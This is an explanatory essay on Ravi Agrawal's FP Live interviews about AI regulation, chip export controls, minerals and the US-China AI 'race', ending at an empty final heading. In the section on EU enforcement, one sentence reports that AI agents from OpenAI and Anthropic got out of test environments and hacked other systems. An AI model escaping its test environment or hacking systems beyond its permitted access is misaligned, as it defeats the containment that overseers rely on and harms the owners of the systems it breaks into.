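# Ravi Agrawal's FP Live conversations on artificial intelligence and geopolitics

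## What is FP Live, and how does Agrawal use it to ask about AI?

Ravi Agrawal is the editor in chief of *Foreign Policy*, an American magazine about international affairs, and the host of FP Live, its weekly interview programme. FP Live mostly covers wars, elections, trade and diplomacy. Since 2023 Agrawal has also used it to ask who should regulate artificial intelligence (AI), which countries gain power from it, and how it affects war, elections, work and the economy.

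Agrawal's guests on AI have come from government, research and finance. Alondra Nelson, a sociologist, led the White House science office for part of 2022. Paul Scharre writes about military AI at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Chris Miller is a historian of the semiconductor industry, and Jared Cohen is president of global affairs at the bank Goldman Sachs. Mara Karlin was an assistant secretary of defense under President Joe Biden, and the economist Jared Bernstein was one of Biden's advisers. None of the six builds AI systems, and the conversations are mainly about how governments, armies and markets use the technology.

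Four terms come up often. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. AI chips are advanced processors for training and running large AI models. Export controls are government limits on selling chips, chipmaking equipment or other technology abroad. A deepfake is realistic audio, or a realistic image or video of a person, made or altered with AI.

### Agrawal's career and approach

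Agrawal worked full-time for CNN on three continents for more than a decade and headed its New Delhi bureau, according to the Doha Forum speaker biography *Ravi Agrawal*. He also wrote *India Connected*, a book on how the smartphone is changing India, so he had already examined one technology's effects on a society before he began asking people about AI. He joined Foreign Policy as managing editor in 2018 and became editor in chief two years later.

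Agrawal, who was born in London and grew up in Kolkata, calls himself an "insider outsider". In *Insider Outsider* (2026), an August interview with Maurice Oniang'o for Columbia Journalism Review, he explained what that means for his editing. He complained that American outlets tend to filter foreign news by asking first what it means for Washington. A story that matters somewhere else, he said, is "important in and of itself". He had acted on this view in March 2026, when Foreign Policy lifted its paywall on its Iran war coverage for 48 hours. The magazine depends on subscriptions, so the decision had a cost, but Agrawal wanted "a broader global group" to be able to read the articles.

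He also told Oniang'o that the magazine is nonpartisan and had been very critical of the Biden administration. Nelson, Karlin and Bernstein all worked for Biden, so how Agrawal treats them in the AI interviews should show whether he is as even-handed as he says.

The outsider's approach is easy to see in FP Live's general range of subjects, which includes whole episodes on Haiti, South Africa's foreign policy and how Indonesia sees the world. The titles of the AI episodes show less of it. "Chip Wars in a Trump 2.0 World" and "Can China Catch Up on AI?" both present a contest between the United States and China and leave out other countries. Titles are only a rough guide, though, and Cohen's interest in countries that can tip the balance between larger powers gave Agrawal at least one opening to look beyond the two rivals.

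### How the programme works

Each week Agrawal interviews a policymaker or an expert on one issue in world politics. Subscribers can watch live and send in questions, and Foreign Policy then releases the conversation as a podcast, usually 30 to 50 minutes long. The episode notes include suggested reading, much of it from the magazine. Agrawal is nearly always the host, though Dan Ephron, the executive editor, moderated a debate on the Iran war in March 2026.

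The magazine also prints edited transcripts of many interviews, some under Agrawal's byline, so a reader could mistake a guest's views for his. In July 2024 he interviewed Singapore's defence minister, Ng Eng Hen, on stage at the Aspen Security Forum. Foreign Policy lists the interview in one place as "Ravi Agrawal: How Singapore Manages U.S.-China Tensions" and in another as a transcript with the same title. A month earlier, "Capitalism Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It." appeared under his byline alongside his interview with the investor Ruchir Sharma, whose new book makes roughly that case.

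Some episodes are recordings of conference panels. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, Agrawal chaired a discussion of cybersecurity with Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, and four others, including the European commissioner for defence and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross. A year later he chaired panels on critical materials at Davos and on trade wars at the Munich Security Conference. Foreign Policy lists the 2025 discussion at 47 minutes, an average of under ten minutes for each guest, which leaves little room to pursue an evasive answer. The one-on-one interviews are much better evidence of where Agrawal presses a guest.

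Agrawal also gives his own views on the show. In ask-me-anything episodes, a colleague, usually the executive producer Dana Sherne, asks him the audience's questions. Foreign Policy released four of these between the end of April 2025 and the spring of 2026, covering Donald Trump's first 100 days back in office, Agrawal's visit to China and India, the general state of the world, and the Iran war. By September 2025 he had also begun adding a short solo segment to ordinary episodes, first called "One Thing" and later "Ravi's Read". In it he comments on the week's news, often on a subject unrelated to the interview.

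The Goldman Sachs Global Institute, which Cohen co-heads, sponsors the series that includes two of his appearances, on European defence in August 2025 and on sovereign wealth funds that December. Neither episode was about AI, but the sponsorship is relevant to judging how hard Agrawal questions him.

### Telling a question from an opinion

An interviewer can put a position to a guest because he holds it, because the guest's critics hold it, or because it will get a good answer. A listener often can't tell which from the question alone, so it helps to sort what an episode contains before concluding what Agrawal thinks.

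When Karlin came on in June 2025 to discuss the future of war, the framing question in the Foreign Policy notes was whether countries and their policymakers are prepared. Just before it, the notes state the premise that drones are increasingly decisive and, together with AI, are transforming "the very nature of warfare". A guest who thought drones had changed tactics but not the nature of war would have to challenge a premise that the introduction presented as settled.

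The following week's episode, on China and AI, rests on more assumptions. Its title, "Can China Catch Up on AI?", implies that China is behind. The notes describe a "race for artificial intelligence supremacy" beneath the trade talks then under way between Washington and Beijing, and include the question of who is winning. This framing assumes that there is a race, that it is between two countries, and that one of them can win. People who study AI policy dispute each of these assumptions. But they aren't necessarily Agrawal's own beliefs. They were common in Washington in 2025, and an interviewer may start from common assumptions to see whether the guest will challenge them.

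Some framings commit the host to much less. The notes for the Bernstein interview open with two questions: whether the AI boom is a bubble and what happens if it pops. The second is conditional, so a guest could answer it fully while denying that there is a bubble.

Bernstein did not deny it. Foreign Policy describes him as having come on "to sound the alarm" about growth and investment in AI. The warning was Bernstein's. Agrawal gave his own view in the episode's solo segment, where he talked about the first meeting in six years between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping. The episode therefore includes Agrawal's question about AI but not his opinion on it.

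Agrawal's own view here means an opinion that he states as his own in an ask-me-anything episode, a solo segment or a signed article that is not a transcript. He is willing to state such opinions. In May 2026 he published an article with the headline "Iran Could Be Trump's Greatest Failure", and the programme carried his reading of the war the same week. A cautious question from him about AI is therefore not evidence that he withholds his opinions on principle.

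The episode notes are unsigned and generally refer to Agrawal in the third person. Sometimes he is clearly the writer, as when the notes to an interview with Iran's former foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, explain in the first person why he wanted an Iranian leader on the show. But the notes are mostly evidence of how the programme presents a subject. The transcript or recording is needed to establish what Agrawal asked and what he did when an answer fell short.

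### The AI episodes and their share of the programme

The interviews with Nelson, on who should regulate AI, and Scharre, on AI and national power, belong to the early part of the series, which begins in 2023. The later episodes on AI or AI chips are these:

- **13 December 2024:** "Chip Wars in a Trump 2.0 World", with Chris Miller, on China's attempt to catch up in semiconductors and what the AI boom changes.
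- **Spring 2025:** "The Geopolitics of AI", with Jared Cohen, on which countries stand to gain from the technology.
- **Early June 2025:** "The Future of War", with Mara Karlin, on drones, AI and whether governments are ready for them.
- **Mid-June 2025:** "Can China Catch Up on AI?", on who leads and who controls the supply chains behind chips and models.
- **About 31 October 2025:** "Is the AI Economy a Bubble?", with Jared Bernstein, on investment in AI and what would follow a crash.

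AI is a small part of the programme. Foreign Policy's listings include 148 episodes from 23 February 2024 to the second week of June 2026, not counting about five missing weeks in March and April 2025. Four of them, a little under 3 percent, have AI or AI chips as a declared subject. Cohen's conversation falls in the missing weeks, and adding it barely changes the share.

The four AI episodes also all came out within eleven months, from December 2024 to October 2025. None of the 45 episodes that Foreign Policy released between late February and the end of October 2024 has AI in its title. About a third dealt with the American election or the candidates' foreign policies, and another large group with Gaza, Israel and Iran. The closest to an AI episode was Fareed Zakaria's in May 2024, about his book on revolutions and the backlash against them, where technology was one of the forces discussed.

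A count based on titles and notes can miss discussions of AI that come up in the middle of a conversation about something else or through an audience question. The notes to an August 2024 episode on Kamala Harris's foreign policy mention AI only in recommending an article on her role in the Biden administration's AI policy. Several episodes also deal with things that the AI industry depends on. One in late 2025 covered critical minerals, and another in spring 2026 covered how the closure of the Strait of Hormuz was disrupting industries that included semiconductors. AI would still be a minor subject on FP Live if all of these were counted.

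Foreign Policy lists 42 more episodes after the Bernstein interview, up to the week the World Cup opened in June 2026, and none has a title about AI. For the later months, the obvious explanation is the war that began when the United States and Israel struck Iran at the end of February 2026. Of the 19 episodes from the start of the war onward, 14 were about the war or its consequences.

The war cannot be the whole reason, because 23 of the 42 episodes came out before it started. In those four months, Agrawal covered solar power, women's rights, Greenland and, in four episodes, Venezuela. A more likely reason is that a weekly foreign policy programme follows governments, and covers AI when it becomes part of something they are already fighting over. The AI episodes of 2024 and 2025 mostly fit that pattern. Miller's came as Trump prepared to return with new tariffs, and the one on China came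 during a week of trade talks.

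## Who should write the rules for AI, and can rival powers agree on them?

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of executives and researchers signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Foreign Policy's *Is AI Out of Control?* (2023), Agrawal's 42-minute conversation with Alondra Nelson, came out three days later and began with this warning.

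Foreign Policy introduced the conversation by asking why these scientists don't just stop if they are so worried. It answered that stopping is easier said than done, that AI has innumerable benefits, and that nuclear scientists "didn't stop until they perfected the bomb." The comparison is the programme's framing and not necessarily Agrawal's own view.

### The nuclear comparison

The comparison works well as a description of how scientists behave. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, at the end of 1944, once it was clear that Germany would not have a bomb. Almost nobody followed him. In March 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to pause for six months before training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. No leading company paused, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI,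 that July. A developer who expects rivals to continue has little reason to stop alone, even if the developer is sincerely worried.

The comparison works less well on who is in charge. The American government paid for the bomb, owned the laboratories and controlled the material. In 1945 and 1946, Congress debated whether soldiers or civilians within the government should run atomic energy. In 2023, private companies owned the frontier models, employed the people who understood them and decided when to release them. A government that wanted to write rules for AI first had to get information from the companies it meant to regulate.

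The phrase "perfected the bomb" also implies an end point. The Manhattan Project reached one with its test in the New Mexico desert in July 1945. AI companies have no equivalent test after which the work is done, so rules for AI have to cover systems that will keep changing.

### Five questions for Nelson

Agrawal asked Nelson what the rules should look like, who crafts them, who polices them, how they fit with existing law, and how they account for differences among cultures and countries. Nelson had offered an answer to the first question in the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy released eight months earlier, in October 2022. She led the drafting while working at the office.

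The Blueprint sets out protections for people affected by automated systems. Under its principles, according to *What Biden's Top A.I. Thinker Concluded We Should Do*, another interview with Nelson, people could opt out of an automated system and deal with a human, and could get a clear explanation of a system's decisions. If an employer's software rejected a job application, the applicant could ask why and ask for a person to read the application. The public would also have a say in how organisations develop and use AI. The document also called for safety testing, protection against discrimination by algorithms, and data privacy.

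The employer could also refuse, because most of the Blueprint had no legal force. It described good practice for companies and agencies, but only new legislation, or regulators using their existing powers, could have made them follow it.

Nelson was definite that government must write the binding rules. According to Foreign Policy's summary, she thinks Microsoft, OpenAI and others should not be allowed to regulate themselves or decide what the guardrails are. *How to Regulate AI*, a short account of the interview from the Institute for Advanced Study, where she is a professor, gives part of her reason. She told Agrawal that the task is "really up to government and to lawmakers listening to their constituencies", together with partners in civil society. Unlike lawmakers, a company's safety team answers to the company rather than to voters.

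The extinction statement gives her a second reason. The executives who signed it ranked the risk from their own technology with nuclear war, yet they were still building it and competing to release it. That weakens the case for letting them set the limits, even if all of them were sincere.

The best argument for letting companies write the rules is that they know what their models can do and can change a safeguard in days, without waiting for a legislature. But few people openly defended pure self-regulation in 2023. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had asked the Senate in May for an agency to license the most powerful models. The dispute was over how much of the drafting companies would do once officials discovered how little they knew about the technology.

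### One answer, followed closely

When Agrawal asked who crafts the rules, Nelson began with government and lawmakers, who were to "create" the boundaries and guardrails, then added, "or to participate in what these boundaries are going to be". Creating the rules would give government the last word, while participating might make it only one party alongside companies that know far more about the subject.

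Agrawal's next question is who polices the rules, and a government that has only participated in writing them may have little means of enforcing them. But his list doesn't include the question of whether officials could inspect a frontier model at all, or would have to take its developer's word for what it can do. That is a large omission, as the nuclear comparison should have suggested.

He was also in a position to press Nelson on her own record. She argued against self-regulation, but the White House office she led had produced the Blueprint, a set of principles that left compliance largely to companies. In introducing her, Foreign Policy called the Blueprint "influential" and did not mention that companies were free to ignore it. The Biden administration took much the same approach seven weeks after the interview, when seven companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, voluntarily promised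 at the White House to test their models before release.

The suggested reading for the episode also favoured Nelson's position. Foreign Policy recommended three articles, one arguing that governments must regulate "Big Tech's Stranglehold" on AI, one arguing that only humility can save us from the technology, and one on the global race to regulate it. None made the case against new rules, or the case that early rules would protect the largest companies from smaller ones. This framing was friendly to a former Biden official, which counts slightly against the even-handedness that Agrawal claims for the magazine, though a programme with a sceptical guest might well have had a sceptical reading list.

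### Existing law, and other countries

Nelson argued that much existing law already applies to AI. Foreign Policy's editor's letter for its summer 2023 issue, "The Scramble for AI", summarized her view as being that the rules of the real world should apply online and beyond. An employer may not reject applicants because of their race, and using software to do it should not change that. Four federal agencies had taken the same position in April 2023, when they announced that they would enforce discrimination and consumer protection laws against automated systems.

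Anti-discrimination law is a strong answer to the harms the Blueprint had in view, such as the loss of a job or a flat, because a court can identify who was responsible and provide a remedy. It is a much weaker answer to the warning of extinction that opened the interview, because it applies only after the harm is done. Risks of that size need rules that apply before a company releases a model, perhaps before it trains one, and in 2023 American law had almost no such rules.

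Nelson seems to have thought that catastrophe was the wrong place to begin. Her January 2024 article in Foreign Affairs magazine, *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, has the subtitle "Focus on Its Possibilities, Not Its Perils". Foreign Policy, however, had begun its introduction of her with extinction.

Agrawal's last question was the widest of the five and covered cultures as well as countries, but the answer that Foreign Policy chose to publicise was about a single country. Nelson thought AI dangerous enough that Washington would have to work with Beijing on it. That answer addresses a rival that can build frontier AI itself, but not the many countries that will mostly use systems designed elsewhere, and whose ideas about privacy, speech or religion may differ from both Washington's and Beijing's. The part of the question about cultures deserved more attention.

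The same summer issue included an argument that supports Nelson on China. According to the editor's letter, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, thought it might be wrong to ask whether America would stay ahead. They wanted policymakers to ask how the United States could make catastrophic AI accidents less likely in its dealings with China. Two years later, FP Live framed its episode on China around whether America would stay ahead.

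### The rules after Biden

The Blueprint had influence for a while. In an interview with BigDATAwire, Nelson described it as the "rights-based foundation" for Biden's executive order on AI, and recalled a year of public consultation with engineers, industry leaders and high school students. The order, which Biden signed in October 2023, went further than the Blueprint by requiring companies developing the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. This was at least a first step toward settling who polices the rules.

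Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, fifteen months after it was issued. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance used an AI summit in Paris to promote American dominance and to challenge countries that wanted to regulate American AI firms, as Tech Policy Press' *A Conversation with Dr. Alondra Nelson on AI and Democracy* recounts. The mood changed in Canada too. A member of the Canadian government's AI strategy task force, writing in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *When Did Common Sense AI Policy Become Radical?* (2026), counted four people focused on safety among its thirty members and said the others were there to talk about growth.

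None of this refutes Nelson's claim that elected governments should decide, but American voters elected a government that decided it wanted fewer rules. Anyone who believes companies must not set the guardrails still has to say what should happen when the state declines to set them and only the companies' own policies remain.

In June 2026 the Trump administration issued an export-control order aimed at Fable, Anthropic's frontier model. The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *AI:AM #3* (2026) presents the order as an attempt to take the model away from the company. A government can thus control AI through an order against one developer, without general rules and without lawmakers consulting their constituents. Some American lawmakers are still trying to write general rules. By September 2026 California's legislature was advancing an oversight framework, which Mehta discussed that month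 on *The AI Policy Podcast*.

The European Union has come closest to what Nelson asked for. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission, the EU's executive, can now evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had earlier disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the EU law's exemption for research covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission may lack authority over some of the most worrying behaviour.

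The European example also changes Agrawal's fifth question. In 2023 the obvious disagreement was between Washington and Beijing. By 2025 an American vice president was objecting to regulation by allies, some of whom share most of the values in the Blueprint.

### Washington and Beijing

Washington has followed Nelson's advice on China more than her advice on federal rules, although much of it only under a president from the other party. The Biden administration held one round of government talks on AI with China, in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi then agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to begin new talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). The former officials in Chow's report defend the talks as a way for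 Washington to learn about China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That argument should appeal to Congress, but it may also convince Chinese officials that they have something to lose by talking.

On 21 September, Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the US and China, despite their rivalry and accusations of AI theft, were exploring a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Three days later, China's commerce ministry confirmed that the two countries had held the first AI dialogue under their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents and scheduled another round of dialogue for November.

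These steps are modest. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, found no major breakthrough at the summit and described the one-page Chinese statement as light on details. Another weakness is that trade negotiators held the September dialogue. During the visit, the two leaders extended their trade truce by only two months, and if it collapsed, talks about AI accidents could stop for reasons unrelated to AI.

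Scott Singer, who co-directs the Carnegie Endowment's work on AI in China, favors small steps. In *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain*, published in Foreign Policy that month, Singer (2026) argued against two camps. One wants full treaties, although the two governments cannot yet agree on which AI risks are the most serious. The other thinks that talking is useless until China is desperate. Singer argued that the two countries should cooperate even without trust because some dangers don't depend on where a model comes from. A model that helps terrorists make a pathogen, or break into the systems behind financial markets, threatens both countries whether it was built in San Francisco or Hangzhou.

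The main objection is that technical talks could teach a rival something useful. Singer proposes limiting what the experts discuss. They could compare how they test models for dangerous abilities, how they keep AI agents inside a test environment and how they decide who gets access to a risky model, but they would not share specific methods for provoking unsafe behaviour or getting round safeguards. This seems workable for general practice, but the limit will be hard to keep in an emergency, when the detail the other side most needs may also reveal a weakness.

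Singer also points out that neither country has tools that can establish with confidence whether an AI model is safe. American and Soviet negotiators could at least count missile silos from satellites. A treaty on AI would need some equivalent, so Singer wants both governments to invest in verification now. But the nuclear record does offer a precedent for starting small. Washington and Moscow set up their crisis hotline in 1963, nine years before they first agreed to limit their strategic missiles. The new incident channel looks more like the hotline than the treaties, and it is close to what Cuéllar and Sheehan asked for in 2023.

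Agrawal's magazine, Foreign Policy, has followed this debate more closely than FP Live has. It published Singer's article eight days after one by Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, who called sustained dialogue "a strategic necessity". None of the FP Live episodes on AI from 2024 and 2025 was mainly about regulation. The best opportunity to raise the subject came on 19 May 2026, when Agrawal discussed the Beijing summit with the historian Rana Mitter. Foreign Policy introduced that episode by saying that Trump had left Beijing "with little to show for it", and the episode notes do not mention the AI talks that he and Xi had just agreed to hold.

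## Which countries gain power from AI, and does control of chips decide it?

Foreign Policy introduced Agrawal's July 2023 interview of Paul Scharre with the question "Who will win the AI race?" Agrawal returned to the subject with Chris Miller in December 2024 and Jared Cohen in April 2025, and again in the June 2025 episode "Can China Catch Up on AI?" Scharre, Miller and Cohen all thought computing hardware would strongly influence which countries gain power. They were partly right. Chinese factories are still at least five years behind Taiwan's in making the most advanced chips, but the best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones.

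### From minerals to national power

The argument that chips bring power depends on a chain of production. Refiners supply materials such as gallium and germanium. Toolmakers build the machines that factories use to make AI chips, usually to another company's design. A developer then installs thousands of these chips in data centres, supplies them with electricity and trains a model. A country gains economic or military power only when its companies and government use the model.

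Some parts of this chain have so few suppliers that a government can hope to block them. Miller described them in Agrawal's interview *How Trump's Return Will Impact the Chip Wars* (2024). Of the five companies that make the most advanced chipmaking tools, three are in California and one is in Japan. The fifth, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the photolithography machines that print circuit patterns with light, which are essential for making the most advanced chips. Taiwan produces 99 percent of the chips used to train AI. Nvidia, the leading designer, has never manufactured a chip and relies on the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to make them.

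Agrawal opened by asking why anyone should care where chips are made. Miller answered that if the world lost access to Taiwan or South Korea, electronics production everywhere would stop. He added that a government could tamper with chips to spy or sabotage, and cited Israel's attack on Hezbollah through the group's pagers.

The Biden administration restricted AI chips in particular because it expected models to keep improving as developers used more computing power. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, recalled this expectation in *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, a podcast from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. If so, a country without the best chips would fall further behind each year.

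The United States began restricting chipmaking equipment for China as early as 2019 and added AI chips in 2022, according to a report from Scharre's think tank, CNAS (2025). Banning chips limits what Chinese developers can buy now, but banning equipment limits what Chinese factories can make for years because, as Miller told Agrawal, China is even further behind in making the machines than in making the chips. China's most advanced factories contain equipment from all five leading toolmakers.

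### Scharre's nuclear comparison

Scharre wanted to control hardware mainly because of concerns about access and safety, rather than to win a race. His essay for the magazine's summer issue, CNAS's *AI's Gatekeepers Aren't Prepared for What's Coming* (2023), begins with the question of who will get access to AI and who will be left behind. He wrote that AI had spread quickly because open-source models were easy to find online, but that large models such as ChatGPT were now concentrating the technology. He also warned that nobody knew how to make the leading models reliably safe.

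In the interview he proposed managing the spread of AI models like the spread of nuclear weapons, by controlling access to hardware. The comparison works well for training, because advanced chips, like enriched uranium, are hard to make and a few suppliers control them. Restricting chips can therefore delay a country that wants to train a frontier model. The comparison is much weaker once a model exists. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, chip controls can't undo the release, and anyone can copy the weights and run the model on far fewer chips than the training took.

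Four months earlier, Scharre had preferred to compare AI with the Industrial Revolution. In Iyengar (2023), *Who's Winning the AI Race?*, also for Foreign Policy, he called it "a more helpful paradigm" because it combined several technologies that supported one another. The nuclear and industrial comparisons lead to different policies. A country either has a nuclear weapon or lacks one, so denying access makes sense. Industrial power came from using many technologies widely over decades, which suggests that a government should worry at least as much about how well its own economy uses AI as about what a rival can buy.

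Foreign Policy's page for the interview also includes the question of whether the United States is "a leader on AI right now". This mildly challenged the premise of a race, since Scharre had to establish that there was an American lead before discussing how to keep it.

### How much the chip controls achieve

Agrawal was asking whether the controls work as early as July 2023, when he interviewed Dan Wang, a technology analyst who had lived in China from 2017 to 2022. Foreign Policy introduced the interview by saying American policy had moved from preventing Chinese spying to limiting China's access to high-end computing power. Wang did not think China's technological rise was inevitable, and he was pessimistic about its long-term economic rise.

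Agrawal first asked Miller how far behind China was. Miller pointed to Huawei's newest smartphone. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, had made the phone's chip with a process that TSMC pioneered around 2018, which put SMIC five or six years behind. Under Moore's Law, the computing capability of chips doubles roughly every two years, so a chip six years, or three doublings, behind has about an eighth of the capability of the newest one.

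A Chinese developer can match an American rival's computing power by using eight older chips in place of each new one, if factories can make enough of them and it can pay for the extra electricity. A lag in chips makes a frontier model more expensive to train, but not necessarily impossible.

Agrawal then asked how well the American restrictions had worked. Miller thought they had "a real effect" despite many loopholes. For example, American toolmakers could sell a machine to a Chinese factory that promised not to make cutting-edge chips, even if a factory next door was making them. He suspected that some Chinese firms were lying about what they used the tools for. As evidence that the controls were hurting China, he pointed out that Chinese executives complained openly about the difficulty of getting chips and that smugglers were bringing them in.

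The smuggling supports Miller less than he suggested, because it shows that Chinese developers can get some foreign chips as well as that they still need them. In the published transcript, which is condensed, Agrawal moved on to tariffs without raising this. He also left out the most important objection to the controls, that they could push China to build its own chip industry faster. He came closest at the end, when he asked how China was preparing for Trump's second term and Miller replied that it was trying to build the whole supply chain domestically. McGuire discussed the objection directly in CFR's *The U.S.-China Chip War, With Chris McGuire*.

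After Miller described Washington's plans to produce more energy for AI, Agrawal challenged him, remarking that there were "clear climate consequences". Miller disputed part of this. He said that tariffs on solar panels would slow the move to solar power, but that tariffs on goods from countries with weak environmental rules might reduce pollution. He conceded that AI's demand for electricity would probably mean burning more natural gas.

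China was building so many factories for midrange and low-end chips that Western companies were already investing less in their own. Miller explained that an American tariff on Chinese chips would miss most of them, because a typical chip goes to Malaysia for packaging and then into a device assembled in Vietnam. To tax these chips, customs officials would have to know what was inside every imported device, including products such as washing machines.

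### China's hold on minerals

China can block the same supply chain at an earlier stage. Miller put China's share of gallium and germanium processing at 90 percent and told Agrawal to take its threats to cut off American firms seriously. Beijing had already banned exports of both metals to the United States on 3 December 2024, ten days before the episode came out.

China used this leverage on a much larger scale in October 2025. After the Trump administration extended its export controls to more Chinese companies, Beijing restricted rare earth elements, related products and the technology for processing them. The restrictions nearly brought large parts of the world economy to a standstill, according to Goldman Sachs' *Global Institute Dialogues*. Within weeks, Trump and Xi agreed to suspend both sets of measures for a year. Miller's warning held up well, because China had retaliated against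 the tighter controls in a way that hurt the United States, and Washington had backed down on at least one of them.

Mineral restrictions act faster than chip controls because a factory can run out of a material within weeks. They should also become less effective with use, since each use gives buyers a reason to pay for mines and refineries elsewhere, but this can take a very long time. China used Japan's dependence on rare earths against it in 2010, and Goldman Sachs found that few governments or companies took meaningful steps afterwards to reduce their dependence.

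Agrawal gave the subject its own episode in late 2025, with the mining expert Gracelin Baskaran. Foreign Policy introduced it by asking why China is so far ahead and how the United States can catch up. The June episode on AI had nearly the same question in its title, with the two countries' positions reversed. A country that leads in AI models can still be dangerously behind in the materials it needs to keep making chips.

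### Cohen's swing states

Cohen's episode had the widest framing of the four because it covered which countries stand to gain, not only which of two would win. He emphasizes geopolitical swing states, countries that can shift the balance between larger powers without being tied to either. He and his colleague George Lee had already used the term in Goldman Sachs' *Navigating the new geopolitical and technology landscape* (2023), where Lee predicted that new countries would "emerge as kingmakers".

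In an essay that May, Cohen described what gives such a country leverage. It may control a critical part of a supply chain, as Taiwan does with chips. It may be an attractive place for companies to move production, or it may have a lot of capital that it is willing to invest abroad for strategic reasons. Some have rich economies and leaders with global ambitions. Bloomberg's *Goldman's Jared Cohen and George Lee on the Unprecedented Shocks in Geopolitics*, a 2025 podcast, gives Japan and India as examples and discusses the rise of the Gulf powers.

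Cohen applied this to AI by looking at which countries would host data centres, whereas Scharre wanted governments to control who gets the hardware. NBC Los Angeles reported that Cohen thought the United States was ahead in AI, but that building enough data centres was becoming a "bottleneck" and the country would need overflow capacity abroad. Some of it could go to allies such as Canada, Australia and France, and some to swing states. A country with money to invest would face a "binary" choice between the United States and China.

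One weakness in his argument is that a country can bargain between two suppliers only if both can supply it, and China has been short of advanced AI chips for its own developers. Washington can also put pressure on a swing state by restricting its access to chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration capped exports of computing power to most countries, though the Trump administration later rescinded the caps. A swing state has the most leverage when it has something America lacks, such as spare electricity.

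Before Cohen came on the show, Agrawal had asked Miller whether the United States and China would spend the next decade looking to other countries, such as Saudi Arabia and Qatar, for energy and data centres. It was one of his best questions in the interview and the clearest example there of the outsider's approach he claims to take. Miller was more doubtful than Cohen. He said Washington did not want to depend on the Middle East and would try to make building and energy production easier at home. He added that the United Arab Emirates' request for large numbers of chips had been controversial because of the country's close ties with China.

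The evidence so far supports both views. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales of tens of thousands of advanced Nvidia chips to companies in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, much as Cohen's argument would suggest. But almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States as of May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The Iran war has since made the Gulf a riskier place to build data centres, which can't be moved out of range. By March 2026 Iran had attacked Gulf countries more than it had attacked Israel.

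Cohen's conversations with Agrawal belong to a series that Foreign Policy labels "brought to you by the Goldman Sachs Global Institute", Cohen's own part of the bank. Doha Forum's *Jared Cohen* records that he joined Goldman Sachs as a partner in 2022, after working at the State Department and Google. A bank can earn money from the investments he describes, and many of the likely investors are governments and state funds. His idea is two years older than the episode, so he did not invent it for the sponsored series. Still, he was a sponsor's executive explaining why countries with capital matter, and a sceptical interviewer would ask what happens to countries with no money, minerals or spare electricity to offer.

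### Whether there is a race

Agrawal's premise that AI is a race changed little between 2023 and 2025. In July 2023, Foreign Policy asked who would win. In December 2024, Agrawal introduced Miller with the phrase "the battle over computing power". Cohen's episode in April 2025 considered more countries, but in June the programme returned to a contest between two. The June episode's title assumed that China was behind, which was a safer assumption for chips than for models. In January, the Chinese company DeepSeek had alarmed American investors with a model that came close to the best American ones.

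The main objection is that the US and China want different things from AI. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) argues that the race framework oversimplifies their goals and strategies, since private investment drives American AI while state planning drives Chinese AI. The economist Diana Choyleva argues in *China is betting on spreading AI* (2026) that China is pursuing frontier models and deploying AI widely at the same time, and that for the rest of Asia the deployment may matter more than who has the smartest model.

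Kai-Fu Lee, a former president of Google China, disagrees with part of this. In Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *'Chinese companies are born to make money'*, Lee says Americans misunderstand what drives Chinese AI companies, and he stresses profit. If he is right, state planning only partly explains what these companies do, and they are competing with American companies for at least some of the same customers. The two countries can have different national goals and still compete commercially or militarily.

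The critics' argument is stronger when they point out that nobody has defined the race's finish line. Some Americans have in mind artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can, but Thompson (2026) notes in *How China Thinks About AI* that several experts long insisted China was not focused on it. On a July 2026 CFR podcast, Sebastian Mallaby doubted that reaching the frontier first would be decisive. Companies and governments would still have to settle who is liable for mistakes and whether customers consent to AI using their data, and would need data centres and power to run the model across an economy.

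The word "race" matters because people use it to argue against caution. In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology executive, complained that everybody thinks China will keep going if America slows down, and called this "complete BS". That is too strong for late 2026, when Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, found neither country ready to slow down. But each government may be continuing largely because it expects the other to, and the programme's yearly question about who is winning does little to test that expectation.

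Agrawal would have done better to divide the question "Who's winning?", because it is hard for a guest to answer it with more than one country. The United States has the best models. Taiwan makes the best chips, using American designs and Dutch machines. China processes most of the minerals and may prove better at putting AI to work.

### The forecasts in late 2026

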